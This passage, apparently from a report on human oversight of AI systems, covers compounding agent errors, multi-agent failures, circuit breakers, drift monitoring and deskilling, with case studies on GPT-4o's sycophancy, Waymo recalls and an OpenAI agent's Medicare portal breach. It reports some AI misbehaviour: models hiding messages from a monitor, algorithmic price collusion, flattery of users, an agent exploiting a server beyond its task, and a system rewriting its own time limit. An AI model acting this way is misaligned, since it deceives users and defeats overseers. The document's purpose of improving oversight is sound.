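Steering includes both hard limits, such as which folders an agent may open, and advice on how to do the task. The team disagreed about how much advice to give. Its supervisor worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. A deployer who just wants correct results has no reason to avoid helping the agent, and can tell it to calculate an average for each fly first. However, it is hard to think of that instruction before seeing the agent take the one-fly shortcut.

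### How errors add up over many steps

Even a reliable agent will often make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If it gets each step right with probability r, and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is rⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

| Reliability of each step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right | All 200 steps right |
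|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if the agent notices and corrects its own mistakes, or if some steps hardly matter. It overestimates success when errors are hard to recognize. For example, an agent that misreads the goal at the start can carry out the next 49 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

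Checks along the way reduce the waste. Suppose a reviewer can tell whether a stretch of work contains an error, and the agent repeats any stretch that does. With one check after all 50 steps, the agent needs 50 / 0.61, or about 83 steps on average, to produce a correct result. With a check after every ten steps, it needs about 55. The reviewer doesn't have to approve every action, which people do badly when the requests are frequent, but does have to look before the agent does anything irreversible, such as sending an email.

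### How acceptable actions can do harm together

An overseer of several agents also has to consider how they affect each other. A group of n agents has n(n − 1) / 2 possible pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair in the group of a hundred exchanged one 80-word message a day, about the average length in the Magentic-One example, reading a day's messages would take more than 26 hours.

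Designers can reduce the number of connections between agents by routing all messages through a coordinator. If one of a hundred agents is the coordinator, there are 99 links instead of 4,950, but a fault in the coordinator can affect all the agents. Agents can still affect each other without exchanging messages, by changing the same files, spending the same budget or reacting to each other's prices.

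*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two simple pricing programs that in 2011 raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $24 million. A seller could sensibly use a program that always charges 1 per cent less than a competitor, or one that always charges 27 per cent more. But if two competing sellers use these rules against each other, prices rise by about 26 per cent each round, and a $50 book costs more than $1 million after 44 rounds.

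Shared resources cause similar problems. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes agents that draw on a common energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current need, but together the withdrawals can empty the reserve. An overseer who reviewed each withdrawal separately might approve them all.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a worse result than one they could all have accepted. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, and this harms someone else.

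To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they move left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times, or 77.5 per cent. Models without this training failed twice. Because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the failure rate does not indicate how often accidents would happen on real roads. But each model had learned a rule that works in its own country, so testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem. Using a single rule for every car on the same road would solve it.

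As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which 15 language models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Slight overuse can be enough to cause a collapse. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, starts full, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Newer models may manage such resources better, and an overseer could also prevent this collapse by limiting each agent to 10 tonnes a month.

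Collusion between agents is harder to see. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), one language model had to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 18 per cent of the time. This suggests that an overseer could read every message and still miss what the agents are communicating. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment measured whether models can collude this way and not how likely they are to try it on their own.

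Agents may be able to coordinate without sending each other messages. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins then rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition. The pattern strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Researchers found this pattern by comparing margins, without needing to know how the algorithms worked.

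### How often groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs with seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent, and the researchers sorted the causes into 14 types. The models were older, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

The types of failure may be more useful to an overseer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, attributes 32.3 per cent of failures to misalignment between agents. This includes 13.2 per cent in which an agent's action contradicted its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The most common type it lists, at 15.7 per cent, was repeating a step already completed. Agents withheld information from each other in only 0.8 per cent of failures. Many failures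 in groups therefore seem to be ordinary faults that a developer can find and repair.

A more recent study found an even higher failure rate. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gave 200 web tasks to each of three frameworks and confirmed 536 failures in 600 runs, or 89 per cent, though most of the tasks came from a deliberately hard collection. A failed task also doesn't necessarily cause harm. An agent that can't find a train timetable wastes money, but a person who needs the timetable will notice the failure.

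Reviewers often miss faults in the process itself. *MASIF* (2026) used an AI judge to search 1,828 records of multi-agent runs for what it calls implicit failures. Two people then checked 45 of the records and found 21 failures that the judge had missed, spread across 11 records. Both people independently found only five of the 21, so adding a second human reviewer would help, but a single reviewer can't be relied on to find every failure.

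*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that groups of agents were better than single agents at getting the job done but worse at acting as people would want. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) explains much of the difference by diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own part of the work and none looked after the safety of the whole. The human overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example ran the same risk. Having the agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the entire system.

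*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents in a group acted could greatly change the outcome, so a deployer who rearranges a tested group has to test it again.

These results don't prove that perfectly safe agents become dangerous in groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that none of the studies it reviews showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also reports contrary evidence. Agents trained on rewards for the group's results almost always refused harmful actions. None joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 per cent of the agents acting as engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report.

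Whether 99 per cent is enough depends on the organisation's rules. If someone asks 100 such agents to sign the falsified report, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of signing, the chance that at least one signs is about 63 per cent. The report would almost certainly fail if it needed every signature, but would probably pass if it needed only one.

The largest group that researchers have been able to observe is on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), Manik and Wang analysed 39,026 posts and found that about 18 per cent contained language urging action, while toxic replies were rare. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that other agents were more likely to respond to such posts with warnings about unsafe behaviour,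 and cites evidence that people had started many of the events that went viral. Researchers can find patterns among millions of agents without reading every post, but they need to know which accounts people are directing before they can say what the agents do by themselves.

### What "impossible" could mean

Some sceptics conclude that people cannot oversee such systems at all. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, cite an argument that controlling advanced AI is fundamentally impossible, and they think it is far from clear that anyone can ever control it robustly. Gaube and colleagues make the narrower claim that real-time oversight of multi-agent systems may be infeasible, and that these systems may need built-in limits before deployment.

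Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, two words that laws and guidelines often use interchangeably. Control prevents failures, either through limits that people set in advance or through action while the system runs. Oversight means governing the system, or detecting failures so that people can repair the damage or prevent them from happening again. A clerk who notices a suspicious payment is exercising oversight, and if she blocks it she is exercising control. Oversight can prevent harm only if some form of control is available.

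They describe several conditions under which people cannot supervise a system in real time:

- It acts too fast, like the electronics that inject fuel into a car engine.
- People can see what it does but can't judge the effects, as with many code changes in complex software.
- Harm occurs before a person has had time to understand the problem and react.

An overseer who needs 30 seconds to understand a payment can't stop one that becomes final after two seconds. More staff won't help, because each person would also need 30 seconds. As with other fast systems, a bank needs to set limits in advance or have a way to reverse payments. Limits work for fuel injection because engineers know the system well and can define what it is allowed to do. If people can neither define the limits nor repair the damage, Manheim and Homewood's argument implies that nobody is meaningfully supervising the system,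 even if its documents name a supervisor.

They suggest roughly measuring how well supervision works by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If logs cover 80 per cent of a group's actions, reviewers detect half of the harmful ones in the logs, and the company can undo 90 per cent of those, then it can undo 36 per cent of all harmful actions (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). Better reviewers could raise this to at most 72 per cent, because some actions are missing from the logs and others can't be undone.

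The claim that oversight is impossible is therefore much more convincing for following every message between a hundred agents than for limiting what the group can do. There are too many messages to read, and some may hide their meaning. But a fishing quota protects the lake whatever the agents say to each other, and a payment limit works the same way even if every agent runs on an opaque network. Such limits cover only harms that someone has foreseen and can block. The German petrol stations could have stayed within any reasonable price limit while their margins rose, so an overseer also needs statistics on the group's results.

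### Identities, logs and limits

To limit a group of agents, an organisation first has to know which agents belong to it. Hammond and colleagues propose giving agents unique identifiers, which would also let people and other agents check an agent's past conduct. Each identifier should be traceable to the agent's owner. Otherwise, an agent with a €50 spending limit could start 19 copies of itself, each with the same limit, and together they could spend €1,000.

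A shared log can record which agent did what, when, and at whose request. Without one, investigators have to combine separate records, and clocks that differ by a minute can make an effect appear to come before its cause. But logs may contain private information about customers or patients, so Hammond and colleagues recommend research on ways to monitor agents without exposing such data.

Spending limits are among the simplest protections. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents in real use overran budgets, got stuck in loops or kept retrying. An agent that repeats a failed request every second, at two cents per attempt, spends €1,728 a day. A €20 limit stops it after 1,000 attempts, or about 17 minutes, even if nobody notices the loop.

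A spending limit has to apply to the group as well as to each agent, and it has to work when many agents act at once. If 100 agents each see €1,000 left in a shared budget and each immediately spends €50, the group spends €5,000. A payment service can prevent this by deducting each amount from the budget before it releases the money. The agents should have no way to change that service, since Sakana's system tried to rewrite its own time limit.

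Rate limits restrict how many actions, such as emails, bookings or deletions, a group of agents can take in a given time. This gives people time to react, though it doesn't make any single action safer. If a faulty group can delete only ten records an hour instead of 10,000, an overseer who notices after two hours has at most 20 records to restore.

An automatic halt stops the group when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose a hospital's appointment agents normally cancel two bookings every ten minutes, and the hospital suspends cancellations after more than ten in a ten-minute period. If cancellations were independent, chance alone would trigger the halt roughly once in two years. In practice, a doctor's illness may cause 30 legitimate cancellations at once, so someone has to be available to check the log and lift the halt.

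The hospital should also decide what to stop. If it switches off every agent mid-task, a patient may lose the old appointment without getting a new one. Suspending only cancellations lets the agents continue with urgent bookings.

### The flash crash and circuit breakers

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows why stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before, as high-speed programs belonging to many firms reacted to the market and to each other. Hammond and colleagues cite later studies which concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but didn't cause it.

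The investigation by the two US market regulators found that an automatic pause had helped end the fall. An exchange in Chicago stopped trading in a widely used futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. The pause worked without anyone first having to identify the program responsible.

The US also had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, but prices began to recover before reaching the 10 per cent fall needed to trigger them. In 2012 the regulators approved lower thresholds. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Separate rules restrict sudden price movements in individual shares.

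Choosing a threshold is difficult. In January 2016, China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early twice in four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. AI agents might react similarly. If an agent can predict that a halt will follow the group's thousandth email, it has a reason to send its own emails before then.

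A halt also doesn't undo what has happened. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. They could do this because they had complete records and the authority to cancel. A company whose agents have sent false information to 20,000 customers can send a correction, but some customers will already have acted on the false information.

Finally, circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, so gradual harm, such as petrol margins that rise over months, may never trigger one. A group of agents that slowly learns to reject more applicants from one district could also stay below any threshold for daily change. An overseer has to compare results over longer periods to catch gradual harm.

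### When the agents have different owners

The trading programs on a stock exchange belong to different firms, but all of them have to use the exchange, which can stop trading for everyone. Many groups of agents have no such shared point of control. Where agents meet on a platform with a single operator, however, that operator has similar control. For instance, Hammond and colleagues foresee that a person's AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one. A restaurant booking site could deal with this without access to the assistant, by limiting each customer to one table per evening.

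But the assistant could use several sites, or telephone the restaurants. No site could then detect the whole pattern or stop it alone. The sites would have to share customer identities, which raises privacy questions, or charge deposits that make unnecessary bookings expensive.

When a hospital's appointment agent negotiates with patients' assistants from several companies, the hospital can switch off only its own agent. It can also refuse requests from the others and use its contracts with their providers to require identifiers, logs and a staffed telephone line. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to repeat its work. When the agents have several owners, each owner has to make these decisions for its own agents and tell the others whom to contact.

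Testing is also harder when agents come from different companies. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to test their agents together but may not want to reveal commercially sensitive information. They suggest that governments could help, for example through AI safety institutes. A neutral laboratory could run the agents against each other without giving any developer access to a competitor's system.

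If agents cause harm, it may be unclear who has to pay. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm, neither may be liable. When several parties are liable, courts can apply joint and several liability. The injured person can then claim the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. This spares the injured person from proving how much of the damage each agent caused. It also gives each company a reason to find out whose agents its own agents deal with.

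These arrangements work only if someone can identify the agents' owners. A person in a country whose authorities don't cooperate can run an agent on a downloaded model, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that such agents may be hard to govern or restrict after release. Organisations that these agents contact can still refuse to deal with any that have no verified owner, just as a bank can refuse a payment from an unidentified customer.

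## Keeping oversight working after release

Oversight that works at release can stop working later, even if nobody decides to weaken it. The data may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The way people use the system may change too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company was seeing more people using its chatbot ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. Providers also update the model, and overseers leave, take on more work or lose skills they no longer use.

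Maintenance means looking for such changes and dealing with them. The organisation measures the system's error rate, compares it with an earlier one, and investigates any difference. It then corrects or withdraws the system and reports the problem to the people affected. Where the law requires it, the organisation also reports the problem to the authorities.

### Noticing that an error rate has doubled

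Suppose the head-scan tool's error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent. A hospital that checks 100 scans each quarter would expect to find two errors before the change and four after. But even if the rate had stayed at 2 per cent, about one sample in seven would contain four or more errors, so the hospital couldn't conclude much from finding four.

To plan a better comparison, the hospital has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A significance level of 5 per cent means that the comparison will signal a change in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. A power of 80 per cent means that it will detect the rise in 80 per cent of cases where the rise is real. The number of cases to check in each period is then approximately

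n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. For a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases before the change and another 1,140 after it.

At 20 careful checks a day, 1,140 cases take 57 working days. If the tool reads 200 scans a day, it will make about 228 extra errors in that time. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2 to 3 per cent, takes about 3,820 cases in each period. The hospital can save time by building a large record early. If it already knows the old rate precisely, about 480 new cases are enough to detect a doubling.

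Checking more often also has a drawback, because it produces more false signals. A hospital that runs a separate test every month at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false signal in a year, even if nothing has changed. It can respond to a first signal by checking more cases, and act only if the second sample shows the same change.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the recorded rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, and the hospital needs about 2,300 cases in each period. Worse, reviewers may start to miss more errors at the same time as the tool starts to make more. If they used to catch 80 per cent of errors and now catch 40, the recorded rate stays at 1.6 per cent while the true rate doubles.

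If the comparison shows a rise in errors, the hospital has to find the cause. It can run the current version of the tool on stored scans from the earlier period, for which it knows the right answers. If the tool still gets 2 per cent of them wrong, the software is probably as good as before, and the new scans or patients are different. If it now gets 4 per cent wrong, an update is the likely cause. The hospital should also ask today's reviewers to mark some of the old cases again without seeing the first result, because stricter reviewers would record more errors even if nothing else had changed.

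### The GPT-4o update and the testers' doubts

OpenAI noticed within days that something was wrong with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

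By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI to act. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had that version in working order. If a hospital's supplier deletes the old version of a tool with each update, the hospital would have to keep using a faulty update or stop using the tool.

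Before the launch, results had looked good in OpenAI's tests on prepared questions and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

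The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also considers such ratings in its trials, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

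OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its test results were good, and to add tests for sycophancy. But testers will sometimes have doubts about a good model, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. It could instead delay the launch for a few days and test for the problem they suspect. For instance, OpenAI's testers could have given both versions 200 conversations in which the user was wrong and counted how often each version agreed with the user.

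### Waymo's repairs

A repair needs monitoring as much as the original system does. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had to address the same kind of fault more than once.

Waymo's software already included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses. An update dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

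A year later, the regulator began investigating whether that repair had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The problems on freeways followed a similar pattern. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had new operating measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down when it detected a possible one. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

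*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

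California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned how the cars responded to police directing traffic, and Waymo had already completed that repair. The other concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. In the meantime it was keeping driverless cars off freeways but still using them to carry passengers on city streets.

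Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If the update of 6 November had changed nothing, there would still have been a roughly even chance of three days without an incident. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 14 days of normal traffic without an incident to conclude that the rate had fallen at all, and probably longer, because several cars sometimes entered the same closure. Waiting that long with passengers on board is hard to justify when the fault could kill a road worker. Waymo can collect some of the evidence more safely, since it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

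General safety figures would not have revealed this fault. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A good average can hide a fault that appears only in one situation, so an organisation needs separate figures for the situations it worries about most. It also has to repeat its old tests after every update, including tests of functions the update was not supposed to affect.

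### The Medicare breach and the delay in reporting it

OpenAI took much longer to notice a problem in June 2026, when one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Monitoring therefore has to start before release if an agent can reach the internet during testing or training.

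Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal run by another government agency, Services Australia, where it found a way to run its own instructions on the server and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

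| Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal on 19 June, Australian time | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia on 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 9 |

The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, which it could do only because it had kept records of them. But records can't stop an agent if nobody examines them for weeks. An automatic check for commands sent to someone else's server might have raised an alarm the same day.

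According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on news reports, OpenAI caused the second delay by deciding to finish investigating before it gave the agencies the details, and later acknowledged that it should have passed on its early results. During the delay, the portal still had the weakness that the agent had found, and someone with worse intentions could have found it too.

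The Australian government added the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, and government staff did not see it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but the government could also have been faster.

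A provider can avoid much of this by setting a deadline for a first warning, such as 24 hours after discovery, and filling in the details later. It also needs the phone number of someone who can act. Services Australia has security analysts on duty around the clock, so a call to them might have saved several days.

### How overseers lose their skill

Even a prompt alarm is of little use if the person who receives it no longer knows what to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who mostly watch get out of practice, but they need more skill to take over than in normal operation because something has usually gone wrong by then.

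The first overseers of a new system may be able to oversee it because they used to do the work by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, applies the same reasoning to AI. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing their own, and asks when the lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. The article includes no measurements of such a decline.

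Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did measure one, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021, and the date of each examination then determined whether it was used. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

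Before the software's introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when they worked without the software, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

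The study does not establish that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in ways they could not adjust for. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The rate for examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier 28.4. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that something else had changed at the centres.

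Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, in which case a reminder to search actively might restore much of the old rate. The study gives other hospitals good reason to measure their doctors' unaided performance before introducing such a tool, so they can later tell whether that performance has declined.

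### Practice without the system

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or to train them on a simulator if that was impractical. She noted that a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults. The World Economic Forum article also recommends regular practice without the system, and says organisations should require it instead of relying on individuals' good intentions.

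Doctors who practise without AI to preserve their skills may miss adenomas that the software would have helped them find. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients examined with the software and 22.4 per cent of those examined without it. This gap could also be due to chance, but if it is real, about three more patients in every 100 practice examinations would go home with an undetected adenoma. A centre that did a tenth of its examinations without AI would have to decide whether the skill it preserved was worth the missed adenomas.

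A safer way to practise on head scans is for the radiologist to record a finding for a tenth of them before seeing the tool's output, then look at the output and reconsider. In a department that reads 1,000 scans a month, 100 practice readings at three extra minutes each take five hours. Every patient still benefits from the tool, and the department gets a monthly record of how well its radiologists do without it. This works only where a second look is quick and easy. A driver can't make an emergency stop and then reconsider it after seeing what the car would have done, so some jobs will still need simulators.

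### Testing the overseers

A radiologist who reads scans well alone may still accept a wrong report from the AI tool. To measure this, the department can plant errors in routine work, as airport security does. It takes old scans on which later tests confirmed a bleed, attaches a report saying there is none, and puts them in the normal queue. The software has to remove the planted reports before they reach a treating doctor. The department also adds old scans with reports known to be correct, to count false alarms.

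Small tests are easy to overinterpret. If a radiologist catches eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 49 to 94 per cent. If they catch 40 of 50, the range is about 67 to 89 per cent. To detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent with the same power and significance as before, the department needs about 80 planted errors in each period. Combining the whole team's results will often give the department a useful answer sooner.

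The planted errors should be rare, since people who find one every few minutes will look harder than usual. They should also vary, or staff will learn to recognise the kind that is planted and the measured detection rate will be higher than the real one. One kind a bank might use is a pair of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to see whether reviewers notice unequal treatment.

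An organisation has to repeat the tests at regular intervals and after changes to the system or the staff. It should be careful about tying pay to the results, because reviewers can avoid a financial penalty for missed errors by flagging everything, or one for false alarms by flagging nothing.

Planted errors measure detection, and a drill can measure what happens next. In the drill, someone reports a serious fault on a Friday afternoon, and an observer records the time until a person with the authority to stop the system has the facts and makes a decision. Such a drill at Services Australia would have revealed that staff checked the inbox for security tips only once a day.

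### Checklists, experiments and a European standard

An auditor who has to judge many organisations can't easily run months of tests at each one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias, and has a stop button. This takes little effort and every organisation gets the same questions, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers catch none of the system's errors.

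In an experiment, overseers watch a system for a set time, and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. But experiments need people who know how to design and interpret them, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Langer and colleagues also say it is unclear how often organisations should repeat the experiments. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

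That may leave out the organisations that most need an experiment, since a firm with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers would give clear answers to every question. A small test for everyone would be better and need not cost much. If preparing a planted error takes half an hour and reviewing it takes three minutes, 80 of them take 44 hours. At €32 an hour, the rate in the European Commission's cost study, that is about €1,400. A firm wouldn't learn from this test why its reviewers miss errors or which screen design would help, so the more expensive experiments would still be useful.

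Some requirements are difficult to test by either method. Langer and colleagues cite fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. A tester must choose one of them before planting an unfair decision. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

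A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to make the requirements more concrete. VDE, a German technology organisation that sells consulting on the subject, describes it in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). The standard was still under development in February 2026 and covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The planned guidance on oversight deals with how it fits into risk management, how providers build it into a system, what deployers have to do, and what the instructions for use must contain, including the competence overseers need. The standard also includes specific requirements for remote biometric identification.

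The standard could therefore help a hospital ask its supplier for the right information, but VDE's list of topics does not include measuring how many errors overseers catch. If the final standard leaves this out too, an organisation could follow it and still not know whether its oversight works.

### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

Several warning signs are visible in ordinary records, without any experiment:

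- Reviewers approve nearly everything, and the approval rate doesn't fall even after an update that is known to have made the system worse.
- Reviews are too short for anyone to have read the case. At 250 words a minute, a loan file of 1,000 words takes four minutes, so a typical review time of 20 seconds means that most people are reading very little of it.
- Many approvals arrive in a burst just before the end of a shift.
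- Overseers report the same fault month after month, and nobody repairs it or explains why not.
- Nobody has used the stop procedure, even in a drill, or staff disagree about who may use it.
- The named overseer has left, or could no longer do the task without the system.

Most of these can have an innocent explanation, such as an experienced reviewer needing only a few seconds for a simple case. Planting 50 errors would usually show whether there is a real problem. If reviewers catch 45 of them, their speed is not a problem. If they catch seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard until it has changed the job and tested them again.
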